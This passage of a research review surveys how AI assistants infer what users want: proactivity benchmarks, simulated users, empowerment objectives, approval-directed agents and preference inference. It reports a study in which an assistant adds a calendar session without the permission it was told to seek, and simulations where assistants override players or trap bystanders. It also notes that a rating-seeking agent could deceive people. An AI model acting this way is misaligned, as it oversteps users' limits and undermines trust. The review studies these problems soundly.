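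Most models also did too little for users who had delegated work. When the user wanted the assistant to go ahead, it failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 failed in 46%.

### How people react when an assistant oversteps

Oh and colleagues then studied how people judge such behaviour. Thirty students and professionals, nearly all of whom had used AI agents, read logs of an assistant's work over a simulated week and rated how much they would trust it if they were the user. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the assistant always to ask before adding a review session to the calendar. It asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a suitable time with no conflicts, and then reports what it did.

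Although the work in these logs was always correct, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a scale from 1 to 5 when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes next did too much or too little. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant went back to doing what the user wanted. In logs with a single lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action as entirely appropriate.

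Participants minded overstepping more than unnecessary questions. When the user had asked to approve changes, 68% of choices favoured an assistant that asked first but missed a detail over one that got everything right but acted without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15% favoured an assistant that went ahead but missed a detail over one that got everything right but asked needlessly. So if Ines's assistant can't predict how much freedom she wants it to have, asking is probably safer.

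The study also suggests that people judge the timing of help partly by what it takes them away from. Participants accepted correct help in only 27% of responses when it competed with what the user was doing, but in 98% when it was prepared overnight, even if it needed corrections in the morning. An assistant that can work overnight doesn't have to predict the best moment to interrupt, but it still has to predict what will be useful the next day.

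The participants read each log of someone else's week in a single session and knew that they were rating an assistant. In daily use, people might not notice a small overstep, or might get used to it. But the drop is large enough that a benchmark that scores only the work would miss something important.

### Can a language model stand in for the user?

π-Bench, PARE-Bench and Proactivity-Gym all use simulated users, because it would be slow and expensive to have real people repeat the same week with 23 different assistants. A simulated user is useful in a test only if an assistant that does well with it also does well with people.

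*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the assistant more favourably. These differences could make anticipation look easier than it is, because an assistant has less to infer when the user volunteers the facts and is penalised less for a poor suggestion when the user doesn't object.

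*UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated customer supplies a phone number before the assistant asks for it, which removes the step the task was supposed to test. The assistant's score wouldn't show this, because the task is still completed successfully.

Benchmark results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching the model that played the shopper changed an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated shoppers also understated the assistants' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

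Nathani and colleagues ran the same check on 50 of their own tasks, and the differences were larger.

| Model playing the user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: proposals accepted | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: goals achieved | Gemini 3 Flash: proposals accepted | Gemini 3 Flash: goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 45.5% | 68.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 26.0% | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 36.5% | 74.6% | 44.5% |

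The paper concludes that the assistants rank in the same order whichever model simulates the user. This holds for first place in accepted proposals, where Claude always led, but not for goals achieved, where Claude led with one simulated user, tied with another and lost to Gemini with the third. A result such as "the best assistant achieves 42% of goals" therefore describes an assistant paired with a particular simulated user, and might be very different with people.

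Designers can reduce the problem by leaving less to the simulated user's judgment. In Proactivity-Gym, a program with fixed rules determines whether the user approves a request, and a language model only puts the answer into words. This makes the tests more repeatable, but the rules are still the researchers' guess at how people behave. Language models are also no substitute for people in rating trust. People in a study by Oh and colleagues reacted strongly to whether the assistant had gone as far as they wanted. When the researchers had models rate how much a user would trust each assistant, the ratings correlated much less with this (0.23) than with the quality of the work (0.70).

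A simulated user might also favour a particular assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four sets of checks for simulated users by making the user give one assistant more favourable feedback. This changed the assistants' scores and ranking, but none of the four sets detected it. In *π-Bench*, GPT-5.4 plays the user, grades much of the work and has the highest proactivity score. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and human experts reviewed a sample of its grading decisions on unstated requirements, and each disagreed with only about 1% to 2% of them, so biased grading is unlikely to explain the result. The reviewers did not check whether a real pharmacist or law trainee would have said the same things to the assistant as the simulated user.

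## Can an assistant help without inferring what the person wants?

π-Bench rewards an assistant for working out what its user left unsaid, but some help is useful whatever the user has in mind. If Ines can't get into her email, an assistant that restores her access has helped her, whether she was about to write to her client, her mother or a hotel. *Empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later, makes this idea general. An assistant that tries to increase it widens what the person can bring about and leaves the choice of goal to them.

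### Measuring what a person can bring about

Empowerment is the *mutual information* between a person's action $A$ and a later state of the world $S^+$, given the present state $s$:

$$I(A;S^+\mid s)=\sum_{a,\,s^+}P(a\mid s)\,P(s^+\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

The fraction compares how likely a later state is once we know the person's action with how likely it was before. The sum is the number of bits an observer would learn about the future by finding out the person's action. If every action leads to the same result, the sum is zero.

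Suppose Ines stands in a square with four streets that lead to different parts of Porto, and is equally likely to take any of them. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If roadworks close two of the streets, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. Reopening them brings it back to 2 bits, regardless of where she is going.

The original measure, from 2005, is calculated as if the person acts in whatever way makes this number largest, so it describes what they could do. A later version, *effective empowerment*, uses what they tend to do. If Ines can take a train at seven or at eight, the original measure gives her 1 bit. If she takes the seven o'clock train with probability 0.95, her effective empowerment is only 0.29 bits. The effective version therefore depends on her policy, even though her goal isn't part of the calculation.

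Researchers first used empowerment to give a single agent something to pursue when it had no task. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Salge and Polani applied it to people in 2017, when they proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules of thumb, including keeping the human's empowerment high.

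### Moving blocks and landing spacecraft

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with real users in *AvE*. They first ran a simulation in which heavy blocks surround a person on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but isn't told where the person wants to go. One assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible continuations and counting the different situations they ended in. Other assistants inferred the goal from the person's moves. The table covers 100 trials with randomly placed goals.

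| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistants no new evidence, so neither side made progress. The empowerment assistant always freed the person but took nearly twice as many steps as the assistant with a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the better method when such a list is available.

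Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could override their controls. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. The bonus was based on a rough proxy for empowerment, how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations. The copilot with the bonus learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

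Neither copilot could see the flags, but both had access to the player's last 20 inputs and earned reward for landing between the flags, so both had a reason to infer the goal. The study therefore shows that empowerment can improve such a copilot, but not that it can replace goal inference. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can still go almost anywhere, unlike one on the ground.

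Simulating random continuations works poorly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network to estimate how likely each later state is, once taking the person's latest action into account and once ignoring it. The difference between the two estimates indicates how much the action mattered, and the assistant earns reward for increasing that difference. The assistant has to observe what the person does, but it doesn't need a list of goals.

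In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, Myers and colleagues' assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 5 for AvE. Both alternatives did worse than an assistant that moved at random, which scored 69, so the comparison is weak evidence about assistants that infer goals well. The partner was a program that imitated people, and they did not test their assistant with real players.

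In a ring-shaped kitchen, the same assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It was following its partner's lead, as the measure encourages. A cook trying to serve soup quickly would probably have filled the second pot.

### Does empowerment bring people what they want?

Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

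$$\mathcal{J}\;\ge\;\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment added up over time, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, and $e$ is about 2.72. The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- The possible goals are spread evenly, so that no state of the world is more likely to be valuable than any other.
- The person and the assistant can eventually reach every state.
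- The person is Boltzmann-rational, with rationality parameter $\beta$.

The theorem gives a minimum for the average reward, which in this setting lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 2.72, so that the fraction equals one. Raising $\mathcal{E}$ from 0.04 to 0.09 then raises the guaranteed reward from 0.2 to 0.3. But if the person was already getting 0.5, their reward could fall to 0.3 while their empowerment rises, and the guarantee would still hold.

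The first assumption is also hard to accept for everyday help. Ines goes to Porto to see her client or her mother, and most other things she could do there don't appeal to her. Myers and colleagues note that when goals are not evenly spread, the method would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. The obvious source for that correction is an estimate of what people want.

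Without information about what the person wants, empowerment treats all differences between outcomes alike. Letting Ines choose among eight colours for her calendar can add 3 bits to her empowerment, while finding a second train to Porto adds at most 1 bit. *Goal Revelation* applies its results on this mismatch between empowerment and what people want to AvE and its successors, in settings where people control more features of the world than they have possible goals.

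There is some evidence that the link holds in practice, though for AI agents rather than people. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured the effective empowerment of AI agents and found that it was highly correlated with how well they did their tasks.

### A coding assistant that stops at the next decision

The most practical use of the idea so far is Empower, a method introduced in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). It addresses a common complaint about coding assistants, which is that they often write a long block of code that goes wrong partway through. The Empower assistant writes only as far as the text stays predictable, then stops and lets the programmer decide what comes next.

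A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the actual next tokens in a program have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, Empower keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a cut-off $c$:

$$i^*=\max\Big\{i:\;p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_i>c\Big\}$$

If four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.5, the running product is 0.9, then 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. The fourth token takes the product below the cut-off, so the stretch ends after the third.

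Ellis and colleagues use this rule to prepare training examples:

1. They take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. A language model, which sees only the code before the cut, estimates how predictable the rest is.
3. The rule picks the stretch to keep.
4. They train the assistant to write exactly that stretch when it sees the code before the cut.

The finished assistant has learned roughly where to stop and doesn't calculate the product as it works. Nobody has to rate its suggestions.

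A predictable token gives the programmer little empowerment, or influence over the rest of the program, because the mutual information between the next token and the rest of the program can't be greater than the uncertainty about that token. If everyone would write the same closing bracket, typing it decides nothing. But an unpredictable token may also have no influence, as with a variable's name, which is hard to guess and usually makes no difference to what the program does.

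In the user study, 18 people each worked on a Python problem, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. One was trained with Empower, and the other was used without that training and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher running the session knew which assistant was which.

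| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions. The acceptance rates imply that each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model, so Empower's appeal probably came from interrupting less and needing less correction. The study doesn't report whether anyone finished sooner. It used a cut-off of about 0.06, which Ellis and colleagues chose after a pilot. At that level the assistant would have kept all four tokens in the example above, so people seem to like an assistant that suggests much more than the text it is nearly certain of.

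A preference formed in 15 minutes is weak evidence of empowerment in the everyday sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long run.

The simulations measured success directly. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the role of a programmer working on 554 competition problems and accepted or rejected each suggestion. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests.

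| Assistant model | Trained with Empower | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The assistants in the first two columns learned from the same programs and differed only in where each example stopped, so the gap between their results is good evidence that the stopping point matters. But the results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so Empower may have done better partly by interfering less. Gemma also both wrote the training programs and played the programmer, so the assistant was trained on the style of the programmer it was helping. Empower still came first when a different model filled both roles.

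### Empower still predicts the person

Empower depends on predicting what the programmer would type next, though it never lists their possible goals.

The assistant probably infers something about goals as well, because a model has to pick up what code is for to predict it well. Ellis and colleagues even instructed their assistant to "try to infer what the human wants" next. When every likely goal requires the same next line, the assistant can predict that line and writes it. It stops when the goals require different lines, because the next line is then harder to predict. This way it avoids committing to one goal, much as Shah's robot makes the pie crust before it knows which filling to use.

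Ellis and colleagues expect the same approach to work for other agents, which could take an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. But a single cut-off would be too crude for such agents, because it depends only on how likely a mistake is, not on how bad the mistake would be. Ines takes the seven o'clock train with probability 0.95, and an agent following the rule would buy her a non-refundable ticket as readily as it would type an equally predictable closing bracket.

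### When more options make things worse

People often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might discourage them from having the child. It might also never book Ines a non-refundable room, even if she was certain to go, because the booking would limit her options.

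One reply is to give empowerment only a small weight, as Du and colleagues did with the lander. They also suggest combining it with goal inference, because an assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block that the goal-inferring assistant left on the goal.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, change the measure itself. They count the goals that a person could actually achieve, allowing for mistakes:

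$$\text{power}=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Here $C_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it, reduced for any delay. Squaring makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. Suppose each item on a menu serves a different goal, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann model with $\beta=2$. With 2 items, they pick the right one 88% of the time and have 0.63 bits of power. With 6 items, they pick the right one 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits, and with 20 items, 28% of the time and 0.65 bits. An assistant using this measure would therefore offer about six items, while one using the original measure would offer as many as possible.

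This assistant also has reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the assistant does best if it acts after one order and one confirmation. These results come from small mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach with people.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant holds no belief about which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how someone with each goal would behave. Assistance games use the same model. Heitzig and Potham point out that one can blend the two approaches by weighting each goal by its probability. The assistant would then start by keeping options open and concentrate on particular goals as it learned more.

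### One person's options can cost another's

When Ines's assistant reserves the last meeting room in case she needs it, her colleagues lose that option. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a small grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes for the user. They trained assistants either to empower the user or to infer the user's goal, then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less.

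| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

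The objection therefore applies to assistants that serve one person, whether or not they infer goals. It applied more strongly to the goal-inferring assistant once the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant froze bystanders because their movements interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for the interference. The bystanders were path-planning programs, and the percentages measure how often they lost influence but not how much.

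One remedy is to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult in an office.

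### Predicting a judgement instead of behaviour

An assistant can also avoid inferring goals by predicting how highly the person would rate each possible action after thinking it over, then taking the action with the highest expected rating. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in the 2010s under the name *approval-directed agents*.

When Ines moves her Friday meeting to Monday, such an assistant predicts how she would rate exchanging her Thursday train ticket now, being asked first, or leaving the ticket alone. It doesn't have to predict whether she will still take the train. Her ratings depend on her plans, so the decision still relies on a forecast of her behaviour, but Ines makes that forecast, and she usually knows more about her plans than the assistant does.

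Ines's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose instead that she gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the others, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the exchange. Exchanging the ticket then has an expected rating of 0.6 and leaving it 0.4. Asking gets 0, because with hindsight it is never the best action. So the assistant exchanges the ticket, even though by the earlier figures this loses her 6 minutes on average and asking would save her 4.

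*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* explains why the timing of the judgement matters too. An assistant that tries to get a good rating later could do so by deceiving the person. An approval-directed assistant judges a plan by what the person would think of it now, and most people would disapprove of a plan to deceive them.

The essay also describes two unsolved problems. Nobody can rate every plan an assistant considers, so the assistant needs a learned substitute for the person's judgement, which may be wrong. The assistant is also limited by what the person understands. Ines can easily judge whether to exchange a train ticket, but if her assistant found an unusual and better way to file her taxes, she might rate it poorly because she couldn't follow it.

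*MONA* (2025) turns a similar idea into a training method. The reward for each action depends on its immediate result and on an overseer's estimate of how much it improved future prospects. Later outcomes don't change that reward, so training gives the AI no reason to pursue long-term strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise as useful. The method therefore relies on the overseer to predict the long-term effects of actions well.

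## What happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

Ines sets her alarm for six every weekday and snoozes it until seven. Her assistant can predict this almost perfectly and might conclude that it should cancel the six o'clock alarm. But if she sets the alarm because she wants to run before work, canceling it would make her more likely to miss the run.

The forecast is useful because the assistant can use it to avoid booking her a call at half past six. But the assistant shouldn't treat what she will do as what she wants. An assistance game represents what she does with the policy $\pi_U$ and what she wants with the reward parameters $\theta$. If the assistant is wrong about how her wishes lead to her actions, even accurate observations of her behaviour can move it towards the wrong goal.

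*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

### Four explanations for one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)=\pi$, and has to infer both parts from it. There are at least four ways to do that for Ines's alarm.

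| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sleeping until seven | Does what she values most | Dropping the six o'clock alarm |
| Perverse | Not sleeping until seven | Does what she values least | Getting her up at six |
| Habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular |
| Temptation | The run, more than the sleep | Gives in when she is half asleep | Getting her up at six |

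All four explanations predict the same behaviour every morning, though the perverse and habitual ones sound absurd. Most people would probably choose the last explanation, or perhaps the first.

More data about a person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, so watching for another year would only confirm what the observer already predicts. Every reward function still fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Without some assumption about how Ines plans, there is always a possible reward function under which the assistant's choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

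Asking Ines doesn't solve the problem in principle, because her answer is also behaviour. A perverse person would say the opposite of what they wanted. In practice an assistant should usually believe her, but it is then assuming that her words reflect her wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want the money and expect to win because of their cards. Or they may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and expect to lose because the opponent seems confident. The player calls in both cases, but someone who could inspect their reasoning might be able to tell which motive they had. That person would still have to know what each step of the reasoning meant.

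### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
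2. The rational, perverse and habitual explanations add very little to that description. For example, "she values whatever she does" takes only a few more lines of code.
3. These explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which makes it longer.

In one experiment, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

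The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, because a program's length depends on the language, and the last step of the argument is a conjecture. But even without that step, simplicity would fail to single out the sensible explanation. If we reverse both parts of any sensible explanation, so that Ines wants the opposite and acts against what she wants, the new explanation is about as long and fits equally well.

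Still, people judge each other's wishes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An assistant can use such assumptions too, so the result doesn't show that inferring preferences is hopeless. Language models have probably absorbed many of them from what people write about temptation, regret and oversleeping, although models also tend to overestimate how rational people are.

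Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the "easy" problem, the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

If an assistant only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But an assistant that copied Ines perfectly would also copy her mistakes, such as snoozing the alarm. To do better than Ines, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair". In a narrow task such as driving somewhere, people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is good enough. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for running a company. By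 that reasoning, a simple error model is more likely to be good enough for booking Ines's trains than for planning her career.

### Temptation

An assistant with the right error model can learn a lot from the snoozing. People often prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but when the day comes they take the \$100 at once. Evans and colleagues model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of something $d$ steps away by

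$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where a larger $k$ means a more impatient person.

Suppose an extra hour in bed is worth 10 to Ines, the run is worth 15, and $k$ is 1 per hour. She would get the benefit of the sleep at six and of the run at seven. At ten the night before, the sleep is worth $10/9=1.1$ to her and the run $15/10=1.5$, so she sets the alarm. At six, the sleep is worth 10 and the run only $15/2=7.5$, so she snoozes.

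An assistant that ignores discounting would conclude from the snoozing that she values the sleep more than the run. One that knew her $k$ could use both choices. The run must be worth at least 1.11 times as much to her as the sleep because she set the alarm, but less than twice as much because she snoozed, so the snoozing is consistent with her preferring the run.

In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, a figure on a map could eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. A "naive" figure set out for the café by a route that passed the doughnut shop, and gave in when it got close. A "sophisticated" one expected to give in, so it took a longer route. In one set of three trips, the figure ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the figure preferred the café. A model that did not allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred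 that the figure preferred doughnuts.

Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree. The character was invented, so the test compares the model with people's judgments, not with what any real person wanted.

Temptation may be the wrong explanation. When the researchers didn't tell people what the figure knew, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations than temptation. For example, the figure might not have known that a closer doughnut shop was open. Ines might snooze because she wrongly believes the running track opens at seven, in which case the assistant only has to tell her the right time.

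*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a robot inferring a person's rewards with either the correct model of how the person was irrational or the standard Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than differences in the kind of irrationality did. How irrational Ines is may therefore matter less than whether her assistant has the right model of her irrationality.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

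No model of a person will be exactly right, but some errors do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied methods that infer rewards from behaviour, assuming unlimited data. They proved that an assistant using the Boltzmann model will still identify the best plans if it has the wrong value for the rationality parameter $\beta$. More generally, it will do so if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. This guarantee does not extend to an assistant that assumes people never make mistakes.

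If Ines values the run more, the alarm example doesn't meet that condition, because her most common action isn't the best one. The Boltzmann model can account for occasional mistakes, but not for one she makes every morning.

The results are worse for the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight on later rewards. The assistant can be sure of finding the best plans only if it has exactly the right value. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct value does not guarantee nearly correct plans, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. The error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 for how differently two reward functions rank plans. It can reach 0.5, where the two functions have almost nothing in common, however close the assumed value is to the true one.

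This is because behaviour can't reveal rewards that cancel out. Suppose the assistant assumes a discount factor of $\gamma=0.90$ per day. Losing €90 today and gaining €100 tomorrow then adds up to zero, so a reward function that includes this pair explains Ines's behaviour as well as one that doesn't. If her true discount factor is 0.91, the pair is worth €1 to her. The assistant also can't rule out a pair a thousand times larger, which would be worth €1,000 and could outweigh everything she cares about.

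Nobody would seriously suggest that Ines has such preferences, so an assistant that considered only plausible ones might avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate preferences could avoid some of their results, as long as the person's real preferences are still included. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often inference goes wrong in practice.

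Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked at both the worst case and more typical ones. In the worst case, when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But to construct this case, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

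Under a further condition, they proved that the average error is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\times\,\text{average error of the human model}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the inferred reward, and the human model's error is how far its action probabilities are from the person's. The number $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error. The condition excludes some strange behaviour, such as switching to vanilla when chocolate, which the person already prefers, becomes more rewarding. The condition can also fail in simple navigation problems.

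Hong and colleagues then tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the empowerment experiments. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world worked or were still learning the game. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity, and trained a network to imitate them. The more closely the assumed human model matched this network, the more accurately the researchers could infer where the player was trying to land. They found no sign that a small error in the model led to a disastrous inference.

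These results are encouraging for simple goals. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the landing pad's position, a single number. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Skalse and Abate add that two reward functions can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank plans in opposite orders. Telling whether Ines is walking to the office or to her mother's flat is a problem much like Lunar Lander's, but an assistant that has to infer how she weighs sleep, health, money and her family can be wrong in many more ways.

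### Learning how someone makes mistakes

An assistant could try to learn a person's biases instead of assuming a particular one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that attributed the delay to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

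Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Someone who consistently plans against their own wants would also fit that assumption, so the researchers added a second one, either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. When the observer knows some of the goals, a neural network first learns from those tasks how the person's wants lead to their actions. The researchers then hold the network fixed and search for the reward that would make it produce the person's behaviour in a new task.

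Ines's assistant could do something similar with trains. When she has a ticket for the 7:30, it knows she wants to catch that train. If she still snoozes her alarm and has to run to the station, it learns that her snoozing is not good evidence of what she wants.

Shah and colleagues found that learning the bias could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that assistants would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

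In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the approximate planner by training a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward. The network learns to infer the reward from the behaviour without modelling how the person plans. The behaviour could even be a gesture rather than an attempt to reach the goal. This method came close to the maximum score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

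This approach works only if someone can supply the correct rewards for training, and if people behave the same way in training and in use. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, the researchers know the target. For Ines's mornings, the most obvious source of rewards would be her own account of what she wants, so the assistant would again have to believe her. A network trained on people who snooze because they like lying in bed would also misread her.

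Two papers deal with more specific errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still working out how to get what they want, like Ines in her first weeks in a new city. It proves that some methods can learn such a person's preferences under certain conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot points out something that the person seems to have overlooked, asks for new demonstrations, and treats them as more reliable evidence on that point than the earlier ones. If Ines had chosen her last three hotels without checking whether they were noisy, her assistant could ask her to compare two hotels with noise in mind. It would then no longer infer from her earlier choices that she doesn't care about noise.

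### Variety and caution

Another option is to make the assistant less dependent on any single model of human behavior. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with many partners, including less skilled versions of those partners saved partway through training. The agent played better with real people than one trained with a model that imitated human players.

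The people an assistant practises with have to differ in what they want, as the agent that kept adding onions showed. Practising with a hundred people who snooze for different reasons still wouldn't show the assistant which reason applies to Ines. At best it would learn to choose actions that work reasonably well for all of them, such as leaving the alarm on and keeping the early morning free of calls.

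An assistant can also become more cautious when its predictions fail. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built this into a system for a drone flying near a walking person. The system continually estimates $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model. When the person does something improbable under the model, the estimate falls, the predicted paths spread out, and the drone keeps a greater distance.

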